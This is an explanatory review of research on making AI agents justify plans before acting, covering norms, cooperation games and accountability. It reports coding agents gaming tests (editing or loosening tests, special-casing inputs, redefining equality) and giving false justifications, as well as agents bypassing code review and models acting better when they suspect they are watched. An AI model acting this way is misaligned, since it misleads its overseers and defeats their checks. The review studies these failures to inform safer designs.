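# Requiring AI agents to justify their plans before acting: effects on norm-following, exploits and honesty about reasons

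## What it means to require a justification, and how it could change behaviour

A justification requirement obliges an AI agent to explain to other agents, people, or both why its plan is acceptable before it acts. This is meant to encourage the agent to follow the standards of the group it works in and to discourage it from reaching its targets in roundabout ways that nobody intended. Whether it does depends on who reads the explanation, what they can do about it, and whether the stated reasons influenced the decision.

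Most such agents now run on language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. A language model becomes an agent when other software acts on its text, for instance by running the commands or sending the messages it writes. Before they answer or act, many models write private reasoning, also known as the chain of thought. A justification, by contrast, is written for others, to explain why an action or plan is acceptable. The reviewer reads the proposed action and accepts or rejects it, and may be a person, a peer agent or an automated classifier.

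A norm is a group's shared standard of acceptable behaviour, written or unwritten, which others may penalise an agent for breaking. A sanction is a reward or penalty that one agent gives another for keeping or breaking a norm. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes older multi-agent systems in which programmers wrote norms as logical rules and, in some designs, special monitoring agents imposed fines or exclusion. Language-model agents take their norms mostly from instructions and training, and enforcement relies more on guidance in advance than on punishment afterwards. Some norms are also hard to put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of restaurant tipping, where people can tell an acceptable tip from an insulting one but would struggle to state the rule. This limits any justification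 requirement, because an agent can cite only a standard it can articulate.

An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Programming offers clear cases because success is often measured by tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that they could pass by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files, and found two widely used commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code, cheating outright. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5, a leading model that year, passed 76 per cent of one set of these tasks.

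### A failing test

Suppose a company runs a team of coding agents on its billing software. One of them, the repair agent, has to make a failing test pass. The test checks that an invoice comes to 10.01 euros, but the software returns 10.00 because it drops fractions of a cent where the specification requires rounding. The test belongs to another agent, the test agent. The team's norm is that agents don't edit each other's tests, and that a test changes only when the specification does.

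The repair agent can correct the rounding, which takes some work because other parts of the program rely on the same code, or it can loosen the test so that any total within ten cents passes. The screen shows the same result either way.

To justify repairing the billing code, the agent could write, "The billing code drops fractions of a cent. I will make it round, as the specification requires, and leave the test alone." A reviewer can easily check this and would have little reason to object. An honest justification for loosening the test would be, "The code is wrong, but changing the test finishes my task sooner." No reviewer who cared about the invoices would accept that. To get approval, the agent would have to write something like, "The test is stricter than the specification, and a tolerance of ten cents will stop false alarms." This sounds plausible but is false, and a reviewer could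 discover that by reading the specification.

Sometimes the test is wrong, as in the tasks that Zhong and colleagues built. An agent can then honestly justify changing it ("the specification says 10.00 and the test demands 10.01, so I ask the test agent to correct it"), and a reviewer who rejected every such request would block good work.

A justification can also describe the software correctly but misstate the agent's reasons. Suppose the repair agent fixes the rounding and writes that it left the test alone out of respect for the test's owner, when the deciding factor was a line in its instructions about an audit of test files. The plan is fine and the description of the bug is correct, but the justification lacks faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match the factors that produced the decision.

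The setting is close to existing practice. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents that act for different people and share authority over one patch. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put models in small teams with a scripted teammate who pressed for an unsafe shortcut, or who falsified a result and asked the model to go along. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93 per cent of both kinds of test. In another test, they inherited a session in which a weaker model had cheated on the tests or left a false record, and had to notice, repair and report the problem. Their scores there varied more, from 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In larger teams, collective pressure also produced more unsafe approvals.

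### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Someone who asks an agent "Why did you loosen the test?" may want to know what caused the decision or may want a defence of it. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as telling someone why a decision is good, which need not include how the system reached it. Being short of time could explain why the agent loosened the test, but wouldn't justify it. A justification can also explain little. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) warns that one may be meant more to win trust than to inform, and gives the example of boasting that a medical system draws on the best physicians in the country. What counts as a justification also depends on the audience. A team that values evidence will want to see the specification, while another might accept an appeal to seniority.

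Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, connected these ideas to norm-following. A system has explainable agency if it "can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities". It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society "to the extent possible", a qualification that matters because norms conflict. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". Langley's main example is a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. Afterwards the driver justifies breaking these norms by explaining that the friend's life seemed to be in danger and that this outranked traffic law.

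Langley's hypothesis is that any system able to explain itself and follow norms will also be able to justify itself, without additional mechanisms. The reasoning is that a planning system can treat a norm as another goal, so whatever records and reports its goals will also report its norms. Langley stresses that this does not follow from the definitions, since norms might require richer explanations than goals do, or questions about norms might require new forms of answer. The proposed test is a lesion study, which compares a system with versions of itself that lack some component. Researchers would add explanation and norm-following to one agent design, demonstrate each ability separately, then combine them and check whether the agent produces acceptable normative explanations.

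A team that requires agents to justify their plans hopes that the requirement will lead them to follow norms. Langley instead asks whether explanation and norm-following together yield justification. Langley's agents also account for their conduct on request after they act, rather than beforehand. Langley does not count plausible reasons made up after the fact as explanations, and says that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". Language models are such policies. Their stated reasons may be accurate, but the way they produce text doesn't guarantee it.

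Requiring an agent to write its reasons before acting allows those reasons to influence the action, but does not ensure that they do, since the agent may have as good as chosen before it begins to write. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* treats a human decision-maker as if it were a language model and compares two families of theory. In "rational" theories, the thoughts that precede an action both cause and justify it. In "intuitionist" theories, the thoughts that lead to an action need not justify it, and people come up with the justifying reasons when somebody asks. Even reasons given afterwards can matter in the long run, because people hear them, repeat them and draw on them in the next similar case.

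### Five routes from justification to behaviour

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows why the parts of the requirement need to be separated. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of one set of impossible tasks under a loose instruction to meet the specification and pass all tests. It cheated on 1 per cent under a strict instruction to stop at any flawed test and explain the flaw. But the strict instruction also dropped the demand to pass every test and forbade altering the code just to fit the tests, so the request for an explanation may have contributed little to the reduction. On a harder set, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent when it was allowed to end the task by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help and gave no reasons.

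**Reasoning before choosing** could change behaviour even if nobody reads the justification. If the repair agent writes "the test agent owns this file" before it settles on a plan, that sentence becomes part of the text from which the plan follows. This helps only if the agent has the norm available, the choice is still open, and the writing influences that choice. The stated reasons must therefore be faithful, because reasons that play no part in a decision cannot improve it. *Reading the Room* (2026) provides some support for this mechanism. A newcomer agent had to pick up a hidden community norm to benefit from a debate, and models managed this only with an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. However, more reasoning can also help an agent find a cleverer exploit.

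**Expecting a reader** affects the agent's choice because the agent picks a plan it can defend. For this to happen, the agent must register that someone will read the justification and act as though the reader's reaction matters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the word "stake" for what an agent acts as if it cares about, and locates language models' stakes in their instructions and training. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) provides evidence of such a stake. Models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer, and five of the six conformed more when ballots were named, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would continue working with the same peers. However, they were conforming to a majority, and a team with bad habits would influence them in the same way.

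This second route can work even if the justification doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasons. If the repair agent fixes the rounding because that plan is easier to defend, the invoices will be correct whatever it writes. The route fails where giving a false defence is as easy as acting honestly. Anagnou and Salge add that agents may respond to a sanction with apologies and promises and then carry on as before, so experimenters have to measure actions.

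With **rejection by peers**, other agents can sanction an agent whose reasons they don't accept. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) gives an example in which the reasons come after the act. Alice's agent lets her phone ring during a meeting. If it gives no reasons, Bob's agent sees a broken norm about meetings and sanctions it. If it cites the norms it acted on, which are to ring for urgent calls and for family, Bob's agent weighs them and either accepts them or sanctions it anyway. A sanction leads Alice's agent to revise how much weight it gives each norm. The peers must therefore hold the norm themselves, be able to check the facts, and be able to impose a sanction that changes the other agent's later behaviour. They need the cited facts to be true, but they don't need a faithful account of how the agent made its decision.

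The learning step is a weak point. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can infer an unfamiliar community's norms from interaction. Its agents learned only from their own violations, not from watching others break or keep a norm. If the same holds in a coding team, the other agents won't learn from seeing the repair agent's plan rejected.

**Rejection by a person or automated reviewer** can work even if the agent has learned nothing and cares about nothing, because the bad plan never runs. The reviewer must see enough to recognise the problem and have the power to stop the action, and the agent must then do what it proposed. The more the reviewer relies on the agent's account, the more its faithfulness matters. A reviewer who reads the proposed change to the test can reject it without knowing the agent's motive, but one who reads only the agent's summary depends on it being honest.

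A submitted plan can also go unreviewed. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding product, describes teammate agents that send their finished plans to a lead agent for approval. The software approves each plan on arrival, "without the lead reviewing it", although later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. This setup produces written plans, and agents may benefit from reasoning before they act, but no plan is ever rejected.

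**Training on advance approval** changes the agent itself. A reviewer rates how useful an action looks without seeing its outcome, and training rewards the agent according to that rating. The agent therefore gets no extra reward when a plan succeeds for reasons the reviewer cannot see. The reviewer must be able to judge from the proposal what is worth doing, and the outcome must not affect the reward. The agent's justification need not be faithful, and the agent need not give one at all if the reviewer can rate the action alone. If the reviewer also rates the accompanying text, training will reward whatever text persuades the reviewer.

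### Four outcomes

Studies of these routes measure different things, but often call them all good or cooperative behaviour. An agent follows an existing norm when it does what the group's standard requires. It is perceived as compliant when observers believe it follows the norm. It cooperates when it acts to benefit others or the group, and it avoids exploits when it earns its score in a way the designers would endorse. The coding team shows how an agent can do one of these without doing the others.

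| What the repair agent does | Keeps the norm | Looks compliant | Cooperates | Avoids an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the rounding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loosens the test and calls it too strict | No | If nobody checks | No | No |
| Leaves the test alone and makes the program return 10.01 for this one invoice | Yes | If nobody reads the code | No | No |
| Persuades the test agent to loosen the test as a favour | No | If nobody asks why | With the test agent | No |
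| Corrects the rounding and tidies the test file unasked | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The trick with the single invoice also occurs in practice. Zhong and colleagues found that models special-cased the tested inputs, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, while technically obeying an instruction not to modify tests. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but did not prevent these methods. Evaluations therefore need to measure compliance with the norm about tests separately from compliance with the ban on exploits.

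Agents also do favours for one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) blocked the review path in a shared code repository and found that agents made changes for one another that should have gone through the reviewer, even though they had no common reward. A study that scored only cooperation would have given them higher marks for this.

Whether an agent's code works is not a reliable measure of whether the agent follows norms. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) checked solutions to 121 tasks against the conventions of each code repository. For one of the methods it compared, gains in working code did not consistently come with better compliance. Similarly, in *SWE-Team-Bench*, whether a team completed the required workflow was a poor indicator of whether its patch was correct.

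Justifications can most directly change perceived compliance, because observers read them. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, turned Langley's definition into a working system and asked 89 people to judge a shopping robot that had a strong rule against stealing and could afford only one of two items its owner wanted. In all three versions, the robot bought one item, the glasses, and left the store. It defended its choices in plain English that cited its rules, in stilted renderings of logical formulas, or in vague remarks about more important rules. People trusted its ability to obey norms more after the plain-English version than after the stilted one, but the advantage over the vague version fell just short of statistical significance.

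## Does reasoning before choosing make agents more cooperative?

Researchers have mainly used economic games to test whether private reasoning alone changes what an agent does. In these games, models play for points and every choice is easy to score. Written reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 much less cooperative. The few comparisons on newer models show small effects. Some experiments raised cooperation by changing what the models reasoned about.

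The games measure cooperation, not norm-following. The prompts usually give the payoffs but not what the group expects, so a model that keeps its points breaks no stated rule.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows, and everyone receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version in which four players each start with 100 points and either contribute them all or keep them all. The pot doubles before it is split.

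If all four players contribute their 100 points, the pot doubles from 400 to 800 and each player receives 200. If one player keeps its points while the other three contribute, the pot doubles from 300 to 600 and each player receives 150, so the player who kept its points ends up with 250.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
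| One | 100 | 150 |
| Two | 150 | 200 |
| Three | 200 | 250 |

Whatever the others do, a player gets 50 more points by keeping their 100 than by contributing them, because the contribution returns only 50 to the player who made it. But if all four players keep their points, each ends with 100 instead of the 200 they would have if all contributed. More generally, if the experimenters multiply contributions by *m* and there are *N* players, each point contributed gives the group *m* points and the contributor *m*/*N*. Individual and group interests conflict whenever *m* is greater than 1 but less than *N*. Players who share in the pot without contributing are called free riders.

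The prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem for two players. In Li and Shirado's version, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives 200. Each ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep, but each does better by keeping, whatever the other does.

### Models that reasoned more and gave less

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that does not reason at length unless asked. It played 100 single public goods games in each condition and contributed in 96 per cent of them without added reasoning. In other conditions, it had to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and the experimenters prompted it again if it wrote the wrong number. Cooperation dropped by about 60 per cent with five or six steps and was 33 per cent with fifteen. In a separate test, they let the model answer and then told it, "Reflect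 on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

The steps suggest a reason. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finished with a step to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Nobody had told it to look after itself, but the prompt described only the payoffs and added that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were all uncertain. A model that works carefully through the payoffs will find that keeping earns more, and GPT-4o had little else to reason about. The repair agent from the billing example would be in a similar position if its instructions mentioned the failing test but not the norm against editing it.

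Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to write long private reasoning before they answer. Each model played each game 100 times.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Contributed in the public goods game | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
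| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Only the Claude pair is the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and its drops were small. The other pairs are separately trained models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share the same foundations, but the additional training could have made the reasoning models more calculating whether or not they wrote anything before choosing. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with reasoning steps, which compared GPT-4o with itself.

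Reasoning also affected how willing models were to enforce cooperation. In one game, the model saw one player take points from another and could spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 games, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. This pattern was less consistent across models. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often than their non-reasoning counterparts in this game, but less often when they were the victim.

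Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible proportion, to see how such models affect one another. Each group played ten rounds, and the models received the choices and earnings from the previous round but not the number of rounds remaining. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated at a very high rate throughout, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much.

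In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o started at 95 per cent cooperation and o1 at 20 per cent. GPT-4o's rate then fell by more than o1's rose, and the group's overall rate ended below 50 per cent. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that a model's quick response is generous because human feedback during training rewards friendly answers. They add that reasoning techniques, which partly descend from work on games such as poker, may carry over the view that one player's gain is another's loss. This does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. The paper's title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster gave more, although researchers still dispute how to interpret that finding.

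### When players can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game in which agents could choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to it. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among its members. In one group, the sanctioning institution, members got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

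Under the sanctioning institution, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. Sanctioning also created a dilemma, because an agent could keep its tokens and let others pay for the sanctions.

The non-reasoning models mostly cooperated. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the human experiment on which the game was based. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. None of these four models ever free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69 per cent of its decisions, and contributions in groups of o1-mini agents fell towards zero. The larger o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode about half the time, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run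 of it.

Three of the four ordinary models chose the sanctioning institution at least 97 per cent of the time, while o1-mini chose it 28 per cent of the time. Once there, every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas human players did the opposite. GPT-4o did not punish at all.

The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, only partly fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, the high setting had only one run, and agents free-rode in 30 per cent of decisions in that run, so play was split between generous and selfish despite the higher average. Earnings fell as effort rose, probably because the agents also punished one another more.

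All these agents, cooperative or not, had to justify each decision in writing. The other agents never saw the justifications, so the experiment is close to a test of writing reasons that nobody reads. Writing them did not make o1-mini cooperate. It wrote, for example, that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the justifications by type. Agents whose contributions grew over time were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than those whose contributions collapsed. The defecting agents more often cited free riding or the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This is consistent with the content of reasoning affecting behaviour but doesn't establish it, because an agent already inclined to contribute would also be expected to write cooperative arguments.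 Separate tests are needed to determine whether written reasoning drives decisions at all.

The rules of the game also made a difference. DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in this study, where it could make partial contributions, met the same players repeatedly and could expect sanctions. But it kept its points in 77 of Li and Shirado's 100 public goods games.

### Results on newer models

The most direct comparison on models newer than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), which tested 25 models in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, and two of the models played with their thinking mode both on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5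 per cent with it. Both differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 in this study, at 36.6 against 31.0 per cent.

Thinking improved scores in games that require a player to work out how far ahead others are planning, but it didn't change cooperation much. The choice of model had a far larger effect on cooperation. Among the sixteen models that faced the same opponents, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

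The study's comparison of models with thinking on and off has two limits. The models usually wrote some visible reasoning even with thinking off, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more of it. Affonso also made this comparison only on smaller or older models, not on the most capable ones of the time.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues tested somewhat larger models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, and older models without reasoning in 43 to 57 per cent. The reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one. They differed most from each other in the last round, when a partner can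 no longer retaliate. In that round, with generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because, as de Melo and colleagues point out, the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training. In addition, the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did not in their main runs. The experimenters left explanations out of those runs because earlier research suggested that asking for them can change behaviour.

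The experimenters also ran a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, sometimes because they copied their partner or guarded against it when there was nothing to fear. The newer models cooperated every time. Reasoning seems to help a model identify which choice pays more. This promotes cooperation in the harmony game but undermines it in a public goods game played only once. The newer models' training may matter as much as their reasoning during the game, however, because they still did better than the older models when the experimenters reduced their thinking.

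Reasoning can also lead a model to see a conflict where the payoffs create none. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested collaboration in which agents lost nothing by helping others. The private reasoning of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, was full of talk about leverage and bargaining positions, although the environment had no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned about withholding help but still performed poorly because it was not competent enough at the task.

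When agents share a goal and only need to coordinate, the effect of extra reasoning may depend on how capable they are. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast coordinated worse at higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 coordinated better, and more often made the move that revealed information to their partner. Claude Opus 5 went from never making that move to making it 74 per cent of the time. No agent in this task could gain at its partner's expense, so the result is little evidence about selfishness.

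### Is it the length of the reasoning or its content?

These results count against a simple effect of length on cooperation. If length alone reduced cooperation, each added step should reduce it further, but GPT-4o's decline levelled off after five or six steps. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, and thinking made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results also don't show that the content of the reasoning is responsible, because the models chose their own arguments.

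In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied what seven openly available models were shown and how they reasoned. The agents played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, and were told to maximise their long-term total payoff. The number of past rounds they were shown ranged from none to 80.

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. An occasional defection stayed in the visible history for many rounds and provoked retaliation, which added more defections to the record. Asking models for a decision without written reasoning often lessened this decline. The most extreme case was Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return some. When it could see 80 rounds of history, the model cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds without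 reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it. In the other three games, it cooperated every time even when it reasoned over 80 rounds of history.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents reasoning in writing spent more space listing past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced up to 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. However, the invented records changed the agents' evidence, not just how they reasoned about it, and an agent that sees a cooperative history has good reason to expect a cooperative partner.

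A training experiment came closer to changing the reasoning. The researchers collected reasoning from public goods games, kept only passages that considered long-term consequences, and trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on them. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not used in training. For example, it rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, where players gain by undercutting one another's claims.

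The training passages were selected without regard to the choice they led to, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. It didn't just memorise an answer, because it also succeeded in games with different labels for the options, but a general habit of cooperating would work in those games too. A stronger test would be to train another copy on equally long passages that reach the same cooperative choices through arguments that don't involve looking ahead. If only the copy trained to look ahead improved, the content of the reasoning would explain the improvement better than a habit of cooperating would.

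### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

Another approach is to tell the model what to think about without changing the model itself. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tried this in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

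The agents can safely take half the stock each month. From a full lake, that means 10 tons each, which leaves 50 tons to grow back to 100. If each takes 15 tons, only 25 remain and the lake recovers to 50. If each then tried to take 15 tons again, they would need 75, more than the lake contains.

Few of the models Piatti and colleagues tested could keep the resource alive for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53 per cent of runs across a fishing scenario and two equivalent ones involving pasture and pollution. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month.

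The experimenters then used a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Agents that received it kept the fish alive significantly longer. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment, with three runs per condition, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. The large models they tested could cooperate with or without the prompt, while the smaller ones failed without it.

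However, the prompt not only posed a moral question but also told agents that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, note that the method relied on agents knowing the payoff structure. The smaller models may have been unable to calculate a safe limit, rather than lacking concern for others. Even a completely selfish agent would limit its catch if it planned to fish for a year and understood how the stock grows. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could give some agents only the safe limit and others only the moral question.

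The GovSim results don't contradict those from the public goods game, because perfect calculation in a single public goods game still favours keeping the points, while poor calculation in GovSim's fishing lake can ruin even a selfish agent. The fishing agents also talked to one another, and Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, so private reasoning only partly explains why the fish survived.

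The corresponding question for the repair agent would be what happens if every agent loosens the tests it cannot pass. The agent can easily work out that the tests would soon stop catching errors, but this only helps if it takes that into account when it chooses.

### Training models to reason from written rules

Deliberative alignment, a training method developed at OpenAI, is meant to teach a model to raise the right considerations itself, so that a prompt doesn't have to do so every time. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues gave a reasoning model written safety rules along with each request, and had it apply the rules in private reasoning before answering. After filtering out poor examples, they removed the rules from the prompts and trained a model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn to recall the rules unaided. In a further stage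 of training, they rewarded answers that another model, with access to the rules, judged to comply with them.

Guan and colleagues found that training models to reason about an explicit safety standard before answering made them better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. This task is closer to norm-following than the economic games are, because the model has to work out how the standard applies.

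In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to see whether the method could also discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Schoen and colleagues reported the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The new rules required models to take no covert actions, to share their reasoning and intentions with the people they worked for, and to raise any conflict between these rules and other instructions with a human.

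The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. These improvements are much larger than any achieved in the economic games by asking models to think for longer. Both models reason at length before acting, so reasoning itself did not prevent them from behaving well.

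It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from recalling the rules. The training also rewarded compliant behaviour directly, so the models might have learned to comply with little help from their written reasoning. In their private reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they suppressed it. Some of the models' restraint may therefore have depended on expecting to be watched.

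## Does expecting a reader change what agents do?

The models Schoen and colleagues studied seemed to hold back partly because they suspected they were being tested. If expecting an observer can change conduct, a justification requirement could work before anyone reads the justification. Psychologists and economists have studied how expecting an observer affects people. Experiments on language models have addressed a related but different question by varying who sees an agent's choices or messages.

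### What accountability does to people

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean people's expectation that they may have to justify their beliefs or actions to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when this expectation weakens people's biases, strengthens them or has no effect.

When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt the position they expect it to accept, which takes little thought. When they don't know, they are more likely to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning, but only while the decision is still open. If they have already committed to a position when they learn that they must explain themselves, they tend to look for arguments that support it. People who must account for how they decide also tend to weigh the evidence more carefully than people who answer only for the result.

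If the repair agent from the billing example responded as people do, the best time to ask for its reasons would be before it settled on a plan. The reviewer would ask how it was deciding between changing the code and changing the test, without revealing the preferred answer. A reviewer who asked only whether the test passes would be judging the outcome, and the agent could satisfy that reviewer by loosening the test.

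Accountability improves only some kinds of judgement. *Justification and Cooperation* (Xiao, 2012) lists experiments in which it made people less overconfident and less likely to stick with a bad investment because of money already spent. In others, it made people more averse to losses and more likely to pick a compromise option, perhaps because a middle course is easy to defend. It did not stop people from ignoring base rates (how common something is).

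An audience can also lead people to put less emphasis on the facts. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable.

### An experiment on the duty to explain

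Most accountability experiments change several things at once. In one that Xiao describes, players with large endowments contributed more in a public goods game when they expected to meet their group afterwards and explain their choices. They may have contributed more because they had to explain themselves, or because the others would know who they were.

Xiao designed an experiment to separate the two, with 334 people in anonymous pairs. A computer chose how to divide money between a sender and a partner. It could give them $7 each, give the sender $5 and the partner $9, or give the sender $10 and the partner $2. Only the sender saw the computer's choice. The sender then reported a division to the partner, truthfully or not, and the report determined what each of them received. The partner never found out whether the report was true. A sender who should have received $7 could gain $3 by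 lying, which cost the partner $5.

Each sender also played a trust version with a different partner, who first chose whether to take part. If the partner opted out, both players got $4. A partner who opted in was relying on the sender's honesty.

Every sender knew that an outsider, who had not played with them, would later see both the computer's choice and the report. In half the sessions, the sender also had to write at least two explanations of the decision for the outsider to read. The outsider did not know who the sender was and could not reward or punish anyone.

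The requirement made a significant difference in only one of the six comparisons. In the trust version, when the computer had chosen $7 each, 39 per cent of the 44 senders who had to explain themselves lied, against 63 per cent of the 43 who did not. These groups are small, and a gap this large would arise by chance about once in fifty comparisons, so finding one among six is weaker evidence than finding it in a single comparison. However, Xiao had predicted that the effect would be stronger in the trust version and when the computer chose equal shares. In that case, a lie also makes the payouts unequal, betrays the partner's trust, and cuts the total from $14 to $12.

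### A norm, or what the audience wants?

Xiao explains the result with a formula. Let *π*(*s*) be the sender's earnings from report *s*, and let *t* be the report that the sender thinks the audience wants. The value of report *s* to the sender is

*U*(*s*) = *π*(*s*) − *k* × |*π*(*s*) − *π*(*t*)|

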